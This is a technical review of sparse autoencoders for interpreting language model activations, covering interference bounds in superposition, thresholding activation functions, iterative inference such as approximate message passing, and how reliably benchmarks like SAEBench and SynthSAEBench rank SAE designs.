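So far the noise in a score has had a fixed size. In superposition, much of the noise is interference from other features, so its size depends on how many features share the activation space and how often they are active. This interference sets a minimum error for every activation function that acts on each score separately. Subtracting features already found can reduce the noise, and in the examples below this helps far more than changing the activation function. Numbers without a named source are new calculations, as is the whole comparison of hard thresholding with ReLU in the toy model.

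### A toy model with a solution

Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, solved a version of the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. Each of its N features is active independently with probability p, and the magnitude of an active feature is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. One linear map compresses the N magnitudes into n dimensions. A second linear map, a bias and a ReLU then estimate the original magnitudes.

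The two linear maps together form an N × N matrix M of rank at most n. If we rescale M so that its diagonal entries are 1, the score of feature i is its true magnitude plus interference, which is the sum of the other features' magnitudes weighted by the off-diagonal entries of row i. Cowsik and colleagues found that in trained models with thousands of features, the diagonal entries are nearly equal, the biases are nearly equal, and the off-diagonal entries are small and irregular, with no small group dominating. The interference is then close to Gaussian and has the same variance for every feature, as in the scalar model.

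They prove that the variance, averaged over features, satisfies

σ² ≥ (4p − 3p²)/12 × (N/n − 1).

The proof is short.

1. The diagonal entries of M add up to N. This is also the sum of its eigenvalues, of which at most n are non-zero.
2. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is smallest when n of them equal N/n, which gives N²/n. The squared entries of M add up to at least that much.
3. The diagonal accounts for N of this total. That leaves at least N/n − 1 per row, on average, for the off-diagonal entries.
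4. Each off-diagonal entry multiplies an independent magnitude with variance p/3 − p²/4, which equals (4p − 3p²)/12.

The bound covers every choice of feature directions and every linear encoder, so an SAE cannot escape it by training longer. For rare features it is close to (p/3)(N/n − 1), so the noise depends mainly on the average number of active features per dimension. Cowsik and colleagues also built a matrix that reaches the bound, and a model using it matched the loss of the trained ones. (Its pattern looks like a Persian rug.)

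The running example has p = 0.01 and four features per dimension. The bound gives a noise variance of 0.0099, so the standard deviation is about 0.10, a tenth of the largest possible magnitude.

### A logarithm between two bounds

For small p and little noise, Cowsik and colleagues show that a ReLU can bring the squared error per feature down to the order of

(p²N/n) × log(1/p).

The factor p²N/n is roughly p times the noise variance. The logarithm comes from the bias, which has to lower every score by about σ√log(1/p) to keep absent features from activating. This makes active features too small by the same amount.

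The lower bound is of order p²N/n, without the logarithm. It holds for any function applied to each score separately, and for any function that only filters scores, such as TopK. The proof assumes the estimator is given the exact set of active features. Even then, the best estimate of a feature's magnitude is its average given the score, and for most scores the remaining variance is at least a constant times σ².

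The bounds differ by a factor of log(1/p). Cowsik and colleagues write in the abstract that a different activation function can improve performance by at best a constant factor, but in the main text they claim only that the bounds agree up to logarithmic factors, which is weaker. Analyzing hard thresholding can show whether the stronger claim holds.

### What hard thresholding changes

Ignore the noise in active features for a moment. The ReLU's shrinkage then costs θ² for each active feature that passes, and a slope above 1 recovers part of this. For uniform magnitudes, the best slope leaves an average squared error per active feature of

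θ²/4 + θ³/12 for ReLU, against θ³/3 for hard thresholding.

The hard rule's error comes only from dropping features weaker than θ. With θ = σ√(2 ln(1/p)), the ReLU's leading term is ½σ² ln(1/p), which grows without limit relative to σ² as features become rarer. The hard rule's term shrinks relative to σ² if the noise also becomes small. The logarithm therefore comes from the shape of the ReLU, not from the interference, and the statement in the main text is correct.

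The classical minimax risk contains a logarithm even for hard thresholding, because in the worst case every active feature is just below the threshold. With uniform magnitudes, only a fraction θ of the active features are below it.

In the running example, this formula puts θ at about 0.30. Per active feature, the noise contributes about 0.010 to the error, dropped weak features 0.009, and the ReLU's remaining bias 0.025. These figures exclude false activations, without which the hard rule looks much better than the ReLU. About 1.2 in 1,000 absent features exceed 0.30, and there are 99 absent features for each active one, which adds 0.013 to the hard rule's error. The hard rule's best threshold is therefore higher, at 0.345, while the best ReLU has a threshold of 0.22 and a slope of about 1.35.

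The table gives the full squared error per active feature, with each rule at its best settings. Answering zero every time would give 0.333.

| p | Features per dimension | Noise standard deviation | ReLU with slope | Hard threshold | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.027 | 0.023 |
| 0.0001 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.00044 | 0.00015 | 0.00014 |
| 0.0001 | 301 | 0.10 | 0.056 | 0.047 | 0.042 |

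In the running example, the hard threshold lowers the ReLU's error by only about a tenth, and even the posterior mean lowers it by only a quarter. In the middle row, the hard threshold has a third of the ReLU's error, and the effect of the logarithm is clear. But a layer with 4,096 dimensions would then have fewer than two active features per input, too few for the interference to look Gaussian. In the last row, features are just as rare, but there are more of them, so about 120 are active at once. The noise returns to 0.10, and most of the hard threshold's advantage disappears.

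A trained ReLU learns the slope. In one example with p = 0.045, Cowsik and colleagues report diagonal entries of about 1.29 and biases of about −0.18.

They also conclude that most of the error comes from estimating the magnitudes of features rather than from deciding which features are present. This holds in the middle row, where uncertainty about presence accounts for about 30 percent of the posterior mean's error, but not in the running example, where it accounts for about 65 percent.

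### Subtracting what is already explained

A rough estimate of one feature's magnitude is enough to remove much of the interference it causes in the other features' scores. Suppose three features have magnitudes 4, 1 and 0. The first feature's unit direction has an inner product of 0.5 with each of the other two, which are perpendicular to each other. The inner products of the three directions with the input x give scores of 4.5, 3 and 2. A threshold of 2.5 selects the two active features but leaves the second at three times its true magnitude.

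Subtracting the first feature from x at its estimated size of 4.5 and scoring the others again gives 0.75 for the second feature and −0.25 for the third. Subtracting the second feature from the original x at 0.75 lowers the estimate of the first to 4.125. Subtracting the first at 4.125 instead of 4.5 then changes the other two scores to 0.94 and −0.06. With further rounds, the three estimates approach 4, 1 and 0.

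*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why the revisions matter by comparing two older methods on a similar pair of overlapping features. Matching pursuit picks one feature at a time and never changes its magnitude after setting it, so the first feature's magnitude stays too large and the second's too small. FISTA adjusts all magnitudes together. In each iteration, it takes a step that reduces the reconstruction error, then soft-thresholds the result. It needs roughly 100 to 300 iterations per input, while an SAE needs one pass.

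For a whole dictionary, subtracting estimates âⱼ of the other features changes the interference on feature i to

Σⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ)(aⱼ − âⱼ).

The noise now depends on the errors in the estimates of the other features' magnitudes instead of the magnitudes themselves. Better estimates lower the noise, which allows lower thresholds and still better estimates.

### Approximate message passing

Approximate message passing is an iterative method for which this feedback has an exact description. It starts from â = 0 and repeats three steps, where D holds the feature directions and η is any denoiser:

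r = x − Dâ + (N/n) × s × (previous r)

z = â + Dᵀr

â = η(z)

The first step computes what the current estimates leave unexplained, the second turns it into new scores, and the third denoises them. The number s is the average slope of η at the previous scores. Without the term containing s, each feature's earlier estimate would influence the other estimates and, through them, its own later score. The term cancels this feedback, so the error in each score behaves like fresh Gaussian noise.

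If the directions are random and the dimensions many, a single recursion called state evolution predicts the noise:

next σ² = (N/n) × average of (η(a + noise) − a)², where the noise has variance σ².

Any denoiser studied so far can serve as η, and its mean squared error determines how fast the noise falls. The next table shows the noise standard deviation across passes in the running example, with each rule using its best threshold in every pass. The standard deviation starts slightly above 0.10 because random directions are not the best arrangement and nothing removes the constant part of the interference.

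| Denoiser | At the start | After 1 pass | After 2 passes | After 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft thresholding | 0.115 | 0.048 | 0.021 | 0.010 |
| Hard thresholding | 0.115 | 0.040 | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| Posterior mean | 0.115 | 0.036 | 0.009 | 0.002 |

In this example, the squared error per active feature is 0.039 after one pass of hard thresholding. Replacing the hard threshold with the posterior mean would lower it to 0.033. A second pass with the same hard threshold rule lowers it to 0.003, a reduction about six times as large. No activation function can match that in one pass.

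Hard thresholding does well here because most active features are far above the noise. In the worst case it is the least tolerant of the three. If a rule's worst-case error is R at noise variance 1, each pass multiplies the noise variance by at most (N/n) × R, so the noise is certain to die out when N/n is below 1/R. The worst-case errors from Donoho and colleagues, given earlier, then translate into numbers of features per dimension:

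| Share of features active | Hard | Soft | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 | 16.3 | 18.8 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

These limits allow for negative magnitudes and for the least favourable sizes, so real features could well permit more.

The average slope s also differs between denoisers. For soft thresholding, it is the share of scores that pass. For the posterior mean, it is the mean squared error divided by σ², because the slope at each score is the remaining variance over σ². For one-sided hard thresholding it is

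s = P(z > θ) + θ × f(θ),

where f(θ) is the density of scores at the threshold. Raising every score by a tiny amount pushes some of them over the threshold, in proportion to f(θ), and each of those outputs jumps by θ.

In the running example, at the threshold of 0.345, the two terms are 0.0068 and 0.0069. Software that differentiates the hard threshold automatically would compute only the first term and so apply about half the correction. The second term depends on the density of scores at θ, which straight-through training estimates by counting scores in a window around θ, so an iterative method built on JumpReLU would also require choosing a bandwidth. The standard proofs of state evolution assume a bounded slope and don't cover hard thresholding because of its jump, so its row in the first table is a prediction from the formula, not a proven result.

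### Is the single pass the bottleneck?

The amortisation gap is the accuracy lost by using one learned pass instead of solving for each input separately. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an SAE always has this gap when there are more features than dimensions and two or more features can be active together. This holds even where compressed sensing theory guarantees that a slower method can recover the features exactly.

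1. When feature 1 is active alone with magnitude a₁, exact recovery requires its score to be a₁.
2. When feature 2 joins it, the score becomes a₁ plus M₁₂a₂. Exact recovery still requires a₁, so the entry M₁₂ must be zero.
3. The same holds for every pair, so M would have to be the identity matrix, which its limited rank rules out.

The theorem concerns ReLU encoders, but these steps also apply to JumpReLU and TopK, since neither changes the scores it keeps. O'Neill and colleagues say the result is a worst-case statement about recovering every possible input exactly. It doesn't give the size of the error on typical inputs, which the noise bound of Cowsik and colleagues provides for their model.

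O'Neill and colleagues also measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They scored each method by matching each learned feature to a true one and averaging the correlations between their magnitudes. Given the true dictionary, an encoder with an extra hidden layer scored nearly 10 percent higher than an ordinary SAE encoder, and optimising the magnitudes for each input scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding, which optimises the magnitudes for each input, beat the others by more than 10 percent.

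Their results on GPT-2 are less clear. The encoder with a hidden layer had a slightly lower reconstruction error than the SAE (0.055 against 0.061) and used fewer active features. Its features were also easier for a language model to explain, with a median score of 0.83 against about 0.6. Sparse coding had the highest reconstruction error, 0.070, although it used only about 19 features per input, and its features were no easier to explain than the SAE's. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to their unoptimised implementation. On real activations, the improvement came from a deeper encoder, not from iterating.

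Barin-Pacela and colleagues blame the learned dictionary instead. Their artificial data has the same uniform magnitudes as the Persian Rug model, and they tested on combinations of features that never occur together in training. With the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the magnitudes with correlations of at least 0.95 on combinations seen in training, for up to 10,000 features, so the problem is solvable. When they kept the dictionaries of trained SAEs and replaced only the encoders with FISTA, correlations hardly improved, staying between about 0.15 and 0.4 for most designs. A classical method that learned its own dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95.

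The SAE dictionaries pointed in the wrong directions. With 5,000 features, the average cosine between learned and true directions was only about 0.2 to 0.35, and the classical method did no better. TopK was an exception on small problems. With 100 features, its average cosine was 0.93, and its correlation on new combinations was about 0.87.

This may not rule out the encoder as a source of error. In the smaller tests, the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated about 90 percent of their features, when only about a tenth were truly active. All the designs shared the same optimiser settings, so better tuning might have given these two better dictionaries. Replacing the encoder after training also doesn't show how the original encoder affected the dictionary during training. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues continued training the 100-feature TopK dictionary with FISTA, the correlation rose from 0.87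 to 0.94 within five rounds. A single-pass encoder may cause much of its error during training, by leading the dictionary to learn the wrong directions.

The paper is not quite consistent on this. An appendix calls the encoder the bottleneck, based on an experiment that changes the encoder and the dictionary together.

The two sets of results are consistent if iterating helps a lot only when the dictionary is right. The scalar comparison of activation functions assumes the right directions from the start, so its gains, like those from message passing, depend on dictionary learning having succeeded. Nobody knows how close the dictionaries learned for large language models are to the right directions.

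A deeper encoder may not safely replace iteration. In a toy example with three features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a layer of 256 units to the encoder. The encoder then recovered combinations of features it had seen in training almost perfectly, but mapped every input with a new combination onto one of those. FISTA with a fixed dictionary cannot fail this way, because it doesn't learn which features usually occur together.

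On Gemma 2 2B, text classifiers built on their dictionary learning method averaged 95.8 percent accuracy, compared with 94.6 percent for those built on a TopK SAE and 95.6 percent for those trained directly on the activations. These tests did not hold out any combinations and cannot show whether either method recovered the true features.

### Features that shrink and vanish

Some errors remain even with a perfect dictionary and unlimited computation. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) develops a theory and gives two small examples of how an SAE loses features. The SAE has no biases or sparsity penalty, and its decoder is the transpose of its encoder. The features that share dimensions point in opposite directions or form regular polygons.

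In the first example, one feature is orthogonal to the other two, which point in opposite directions. True magnitudes of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 become 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature now looks weaker than the first. In the second example, three directions lie at 120° to one another, and magnitudes of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.3, 0 and 0. Cui and colleagues call these effects feature shrinking and feature vanishing. Interference causes all of the shrinkage, since neither example has an L1 penalty or a raised threshold.

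Much of the error caused by other features can't be corrected. In the first example, magnitudes of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation vector as the true ones with fewer active features, so no method that prefers sparse explanations could do better than the SAE. In the second, magnitudes of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would also produce the same vector as the true ones. An iterative method would find these magnitudes, which restore the second feature at less than half its true magnitude and leave the third at zero.

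These outputs follow from the paper's closed-form solution, in which the best encoder scores each feature along its own direction. This encoder is optimal for opposite pairs, which the SAE reconstructs perfectly, but not for three directions at 120°. If two of those three features are active with magnitude 1, their sum has length 1, but each scores only 0.5 and the reconstruction has length 0.5. A small increase in all the weights lengthens the reconstruction and reduces this error in proportion to the increase, while the error on inputs with one active feature rises only with the square of the increase. Slightly larger weights therefore lower the average loss, unless features are so rare that two never occur together. The output in the second example still vanishes, because larger weights cannot make a zero output nonzero.

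Cui and colleagues prove that the best SAE recovers every feature exactly in the limit where at most one feature is active and no two directions have a positive overlap. They say their results are similar for JumpReLU, but they define JumpReLU as a ReLU applied to the score minus a threshold. That is soft thresholding, so it is doubtful that the results extend to JumpReLU itself.

The reweighted SAE changes the loss to help with features that are less sparse. It gives less weight to errors on coordinates of the activation vector where many features mix, using low variance as a sign of mixing. On artificial data with 200 features in 20 dimensions, this brought the outputs closer to the true magnitudes when many features were active at once. In TopK SAEs trained on the language model Pythia-160M, a variant of the weighting raised the accuracy with which another model could predict a feature's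 activations from a written explanation by 3.8 percentage points on average. Both versions used the same activation function, so the improvement must come from the weights the SAE learned.

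## What has been measured in trained sparse autoencoders?

A trained SAE can keep the wrong features and give the wrong magnitudes for the ones it keeps. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers check magnitudes against the activation vector and compare designs by how well they reconstruct it. They can check more directly on artificial data, where the features are known. Figures without a named source are new calculations.

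### The refinement test

The refinement test shows whether an SAE could have reconstructed an input better with the same features at different magnitudes. Gao and colleagues applied it to SAEs in 2024, taking the idea from older sparse coding methods.

1. Run the encoder on an input and record which features are active.
2. Keep that set and the decoder fixed, and find the non-negative magnitudes with the lowest reconstruction error.
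3. Compare them with the encoder's magnitudes. If they are higher on average, the encoder was shrinking its outputs.

In the earlier layer with directions at 0°, 60° and 120°, the input x = 4d₁ + d₃ gives scores of 3.5, 2.5 and −1. TopK with k = 2 keeps the first two features and reconstructs x with a squared error of 3.25. Refinement changes their magnitudes to 3 and 1, which reconstruct x exactly. But the second feature is still active although it is absent from the input, and the first feature's magnitude is now further from its true value of 4.

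Gao and colleagues found that refinement raised the magnitudes on average in ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. In TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller and had no overall direction. Refinement improved reconstruction in both designs but closed only part of the gap between them, so shrinkage doesn't fully explain why the ReLU SAEs were worse.

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) repeated the test on a small scale. A toy network compressed 32 features, each active on 5 percent of inputs, into 8 dimensions. It represented 22 of them well and dropped the rest. Bal trained SAEs with 128 dictionary entries on the network's activations and refined the magnitudes on 5,000 new activation vectors.

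| | L1 | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 4.23 | 4.00 |
| Average change in magnitude | +22.5% | −0.05% |
| Reduction in reconstruction error | 91.2% | 64.8% |

The TopK magnitudes were right on average but not individually. Refinement removed about two thirds of the reconstruction error, so many magnitudes must have changed, with the increases and decreases cancelling out. Bal says this is because training doesn't solve for the magnitudes exactly. The amortisation gap described earlier is another likely cause, since a single pass cannot remove all the interference.

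Over three training runs, the average reconstruction error at these settings was 0.0143 for the L1 SAE and 0.0106 for the TopK SAE. Applying the reductions in the table would lower these to about 0.0013 and 0.0037, so the L1 SAE may even have ended up with the lower error. This rough estimate suggests that shrinkage explained most of the L1 SAE's error here, unlike in the larger SAEs of Gao and colleagues.

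The test also misses false activations. In Bal's data, an average input contains only 1.1 of the 22 represented features, and about a third of inputs contain none. The TopK SAE still activates four entries for every input, so most of these activations can't correspond to separate active features. Yet the average change in magnitude was almost zero.

### Shrinkage measured against the input

Gao and colleagues credit Wright and Sharkey (2024) with pointing out that L1 penalties shrink SAE activations. Wright and Sharkey's remedy was to fine-tune a scale for each feature after training. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of the Gated SAE paper, measured the shrinkage with a ratio γ. They define 1/γ as the factor by which one should multiply the reconstructions to minimize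 squared error. Setting the derivative of E‖x − s x̂‖² with respect to s to zero gives

γ = E[‖x̂‖²] / E[x · x̂].

An SAE that always returned 0.8x would have γ = 0.8. Comparing the average lengths of x̂ and x would be a worse measure of shrinkage because, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues note in the preprint, an imperfect reconstruction has a smaller mean squared length than its input even without shrinkage.

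Gated SAEs had γ close to 1 on a one-layer language model and on Pythia-2.8B. SAEs with an L1 penalty had γ below 1, and it fell further as the penalty grew. Rajamanoharan and colleagues doubt that rescaling each feature is enough to undo the L1 penalty's effects, and they report evidence that the penalty also leads the encoder and decoder to learn worse directions.

Both measures of shrinkage use the input as the standard, and the input may contain noise. To see how much this matters in the scalar model, suppose that the dictionary directions are perpendicular and the noise is part of the input, so the reconstruction target for each feature is its score. The table below gives γ for the weak-signal example under these assumptions. Its last column uses the true magnitude in place of the score.

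| Rule | γ against the score | γ against the true magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Hard threshold, θ = 2.82 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| Soft threshold, θ = 1.4 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Posterior mean | 0.77 | 1.00 |

The value of 0.77 is the mean square of η* divided by the average of zη*. The mean square of η* is 0.694, which is the mean squared magnitude (0.9) minus the minimum error (0.206), both given earlier. The average of zη* equals the average of za, which is 0.9, and 0.694/0.9 ≈ 0.77. This measure therefore rates the best possible denoiser as shrinking too much, and gives a perfect score to a hard threshold whose outputs are 17 percent too large. In the strong-signal example the posterior mean scores 0.98, so the choice of standard makes little difference there.

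Successful training also nearly guarantees a γ of 1 if an SAE can multiply all its outputs by a constant without changing which features pass or increasing a penalty, because training on reconstruction will find the best constant. TopK SAEs can do this, and Gated SAEs can do it through their separate magnitude path, but an L1 penalty prevents it. These measurements therefore show that L1 SAEs shrink magnitudes and that the newer designs remove that shrinkage, but not that the remaining magnitudes are close to the posterior mean. Whether they are depends on how much of the noise is still in the reconstruction target.

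### Reconstruction at equal L0

Most comparisons of activation functions match L0 and measure how well each SAE preserves the language model's behaviour. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that Gated SAEs did better than L1 SAEs at every site they tested in three language models, and typically needed half as many active features for similar fidelity. The L1 SAEs had dictionaries 50 percent larger, to equalize training compute. Gao and colleagues found that TopK did best overall among the newer functions on GPT-2 Small.

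In their JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs, each with 131,072 entries, on activations from layers 9, 20 and 31 of Google's Gemma 2 9B. At each layer, they used the outputs of the attention and feed-forward (MLP) blocks and the residual stream, the running total to which both blocks add. They mainly measured how much the model's prediction loss rose when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations. At equal L0, JumpReLU consistently did at least as well as Gated SAEs, and it matched or slightly beat TopK.

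These results don't isolate the activation function, because the ranking of the designs depends on the training method even when the function is the same. A Gated SAE is equivalent to a single encoder followed by a function with a jump, so its disadvantage against JumpReLU must come from its training, which uses an L1 penalty and an auxiliary loss. ProLU, an earlier design, has the same activation function as JumpReLU but trains its threshold with a different substitute gradient. Gao and colleagues found that it reconstructed less well than Gated and TopK SAEs.

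Gao and colleagues also separated the effect of the L1 penalty from that of the ReLU's shape by training ReLU SAEs with a weak L1 penalty and applying a TopK or JumpReLU cutoff afterwards. This was sometimes more efficient than training with a stronger penalty to reach a similar L0. A weak penalty shrinks magnitudes less, and the cutoff can remove small scores without shrinking the rest.

The advantage of hard rules in these tests may also depend on L0. As shown earlier, leaving scores unshrunk helps most when an SAE keeps few of them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues mostly used L0 values below about 150, a small share of 131,072 entries.

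### Very frequent features and interpretability

Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more features active on over 10 percent of tokens than Gated SAEs did, and that JumpReLU SAEs had about as many as TopK SAEs, or fewer. When they counted features active on over 1 percent of tokens, Gated SAEs had about as many as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more at higher L0.

The very frequent features never made up more than 0.06 percent of the dictionary, but they can still account for a noticeable part of L0. In a dictionary of 131,072 entries, 0.06 percent is about 79 features. If each were active on just 10 percent of tokens, they would add about 8 to the average L0.

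Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that very frequently active features are harder to interpret, although less so in sparser SAEs. They also suggest that Gated SAEs may reconstruct nearly as well as is possible without such features. If so, JumpReLU's better reconstruction depends partly on these features, and a training penalty that removed them might also remove some of the advantage.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues had five people rate 405 features from 81 SAEs in a blind study, and the interpretability ratings were similar for JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs. They also had Gemini Flash write an explanation of each feature and use it to predict the feature's activations. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was slightly higher for JumpReLU features than for Gated ones, but correlations varied much more within each design than the averages differed between designs.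 Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same text it had used to write the explanations, so the scores don't show how well the explanations would predict activations on new text.

The earlier comparison of Gated and L1 SAEs had a similar result. Raters scored 342 features as 0 (uninterpretable), 1 (maybe) or 2 (interpretable). Gated features averaged 0.13 points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). Correcting the magnitudes had little visible effect on interpretability, which is unsurprising because multiplying a feature's activations by a constant doesn't change which text activates it.

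### How finely benchmarks can rank designs

SAEBench is the standard set of tests for SAEs on language models. It includes sparse probing, which checks how well a few features can identify known properties of text, and targeted probe perturbation, which removes features and measures whether only the intended property is affected. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* ran six SAEBench tests five times each on the same JumpReLU SAE, using different random seeds.

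The best version of sparse probing, called sae-probes, gave an average accuracy of 0.800 with five features. Two SAEs would need to differ by about 0.008 for a single run of each to distinguish them reliably. Perturbation with 50 features removed gave an average score of 0.094, and two SAEs would need to differ by 0.083, almost as much as the average score.

Similar designs are even harder to tell apart. The audit trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, the nested form of BatchTopK, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics showed differences between the variants beyond chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, the best variant changed with each seed. Pairs of tests also ranked these SAEs almost independently, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for a more varied set.

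Some tests give wrong results as well as noisy ones. The audit built a perfect SAE for artificial data, one that returned the exact directions and magnitudes of 4,096 features. This SAE scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs on a test of removing spurious correlations. Sparse probing gave more sensible results, but its scores levelled off early. When the probe used 16 entries, almost every trained SAE identified single features with more than 99 percent accuracy, even though the SAEs' average match to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

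So JumpReLU really did reconstruct slightly better than TopK in 2024, but the difference may be too small for these tests to confirm that it was also better in quality. However, at high L0, JumpReLU clearly outperformed BatchTopK in the text-property test from *Sparse but Wrong*, described earlier.

### Selection errors when the true features are known

*SynthSAEBench* provides artificial data with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. On average, 34 features are active at once. Many features form hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is. The recommended SAE has 4,096 entries, fewer than the number of true features, because SAEs trained on language models probably also have fewer entries than the model has features.

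The benchmark pairs each dictionary entry with its closest true feature and checks whether the two are active on the same inputs. Precision is the share of the entry's activations that occur when the feature is active, recall is the share of the feature's activations that occur when the entry is active, and F1 combines the two. JumpReLU and BatchTopK had nearly identical F1 scores at L0 values of 20 and 25, and similar reconstruction and direction recovery. For every design, raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision.

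Matryoshka SAEs had the highest F1 score, about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. They use the same activation function as BatchTopK, so the improvement must come from the training loss, which requires each nested part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on its own.

Logistic regression probes, trained with the correct labels, reached an average F1 of 0.974, with precision of 0.980 and recall of 0.968. A probe compares a linear score with a threshold, which is also how a JumpReLU feature is determined to be active. A hard threshold on a linear score can therefore detect these features almost perfectly. Most of the gap between 0.88 and 0.974 must come from the directions and thresholds that SAEs learn without labels.

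*SynthSAEBench* doesn't measure magnitude errors, and F1 is a poor substitute for measuring them. In the weak-signal example, lowering a hard threshold from 2.82 to 2 raises recall from 37 to 53 percent and lowers precision from 90 to 56 percent. F1 rises from 0.53 to 0.54, but the squared error in the magnitudes grows by almost half, from 0.262 to 0.383. Two activation functions with the same F1 can therefore differ a lot as denoisers.

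*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used the same artificial data and got a different ranking. It measured how closely each true direction matched the nearest learned one, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Design | Variance explained, k = 20 | Direction match, k = 20 | Variance explained, k = 100 | Direction match, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
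| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

TopK is far ahead here, and Matryoshka, which did best in the benchmark's own tests, is last. One likely reason is that *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reused training settings from its other experiments, whereas *SynthSAEBench* tuned some settings to this data. The large gap between TopK and BatchTopK also suggests that training affected the results, because the two functions differ only in how they divide the active features among inputs. The scalar model gives no reason to expect this difference to have such a large effect once the directions are right.

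In Bal's toy network, at an L0 of about 4, TopK learned directions close to all 22 represented features, while L1 found 77 percent of them. TopK's advantage disappeared at higher L0. TopK found 23 percent at an L0 of 9 and 11 percent at 13, while L1 found 23 percent at 10.7 and 15 percent at 14.7. TopK's reconstruction error was lowest at an L0 of 13, where it recovered the fewest features.

An entry can match its feature's direction perfectly and still not respond to the feature. In the best TopK SAE, two of the 22 matched entries never fired when their feature was present alone, although their directions matched to within 0.001. Each of these features points in the opposite direction to another feature, and Bal's matching ignores sign, so a single entry counted as a match for both. Because the SAE passes only positive scores, the entry can fire for only one of the two.

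In *SynthSAEBench*, SAEs based on matching pursuit, which subtracts one feature at a time, had the best reconstruction but poor F1 and direction recovery. When the benchmark packed the features into fewer dimensions, which increases interference, these SAEs' reconstruction improved but their recovery got worse, because they were using overlaps between features to fit the input. The large gains from subtraction calculated earlier may therefore not appear when the SAE also has to learn its dictionary.

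### Weak activations

With the best hard threshold in the weak-signal example, 27 percent of the activations between 2.82 and 3.5 come from absent features, compared with 1.5 percent of those above 3.5. If real features behave similarly, an SAE's weak activations should be much harder to explain than its strong ones.

Gao and colleagues found some evidence for this with Neuron to Graph, a method that describes a feature by short patterns of tokens. For each of up to 16 random activations of a feature, the method finds the shortest piece of text that still activates the feature and replaces unimportant tokens with wildcards. They then measured how many activations in a second sample the patterns predict.

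The patterns predicted a larger share of activations for TopK SAEs than for ReLU SAEs with the same dictionary size and similar L0, by a factor of more than 1.5. Their precision was only slightly lower, at more than 0.9 times the ReLU value. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that TopK SAEs have fewer spurious activations, because TopK sets small activations to zero. But the method can recognize only simple token patterns, so an activation it fails to predict may still be meaningful.

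TopK doesn't remove the problem. Gao and colleagues say that many randomly chosen activations, especially in their GPT-4 SAEs, do not yet have a single clear meaning. In the paraphrase experiments described earlier, features close to the TopK cutoff usually dropped out when someone reworded the sentence.

Interpretability ratings can miss false weak activations. In the Gated SAE study, raters judged each feature mainly by the text that activated it most strongly, where an activation is least likely to be false. The JumpReLU study showed raters examples from the full range of activations, but raters gave only one rating per feature, so the results don't show how reliable the weak activations were.

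*SynthSAEBench* tested weak activations more directly by making its feature magnitudes more variable. The mean magnitude, before negative values were set to zero, stayed between 4 and 5, while the standard deviation rose from 0.5 to 10. F1 fell for every design, which *SynthSAEBench* attributes to weak activations that are hard to distinguish from interference. Direction recovery improved, apparently because occasional strong activations make a direction easier to find. L1 SAEs recovered directions best here, but *SynthSAEBench* does not explain why.

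Part of the fall in F1 may come from how the benchmark counts active features. It draws each magnitude from a Gaussian and replaces negative values with zero, but by its printed definition those features still count as active. With a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 10, about a third of active features would have a magnitude of exactly zero. An SAE that returned every magnitude exactly would then have a recall of about 67 percent and an F1 of about 0.80. The larger magnitudes would also roughly double the standard deviation of the interference. The experiment therefore supports the claim that weak features are hard to detect, but it overstates how many of them a better activation function could recover.

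### Measuring the distance from the posterior mean

None of these tests compares an SAE's magnitudes with the posterior mean. Artificial data would make the comparison fairly simple, because the true magnitudes are known.

1. Choose a dictionary entry that closely matches one true feature.
2. Record its pre-activation and the feature's true magnitude on many inputs.
3. Sort the inputs into narrow ranges of pre-activation and average the true magnitudes in each range. These averages estimate η*.
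4. In each range, square the difference between the SAE's output and η*, and weight it by the share of inputs in the range. The total estimates the excess risk.

This requires no assumption about the shape of the noise or the slab. The outputs need to be multiplied by the length of the decoder direction to put them on the same scale as the true magnitudes. *SynthSAEBench* generates about 300,000 inputs per second, so ten million would take about half a minute and would include about 10,000 occurrences of a feature active on 0.1 percent of inputs.

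The comparison would work best for entries that match a single feature. If an entry responds to a mixture of features, its error against any one of them includes both a wrong direction and a wrong magnitude, and changing the activation function can correct only the magnitude.
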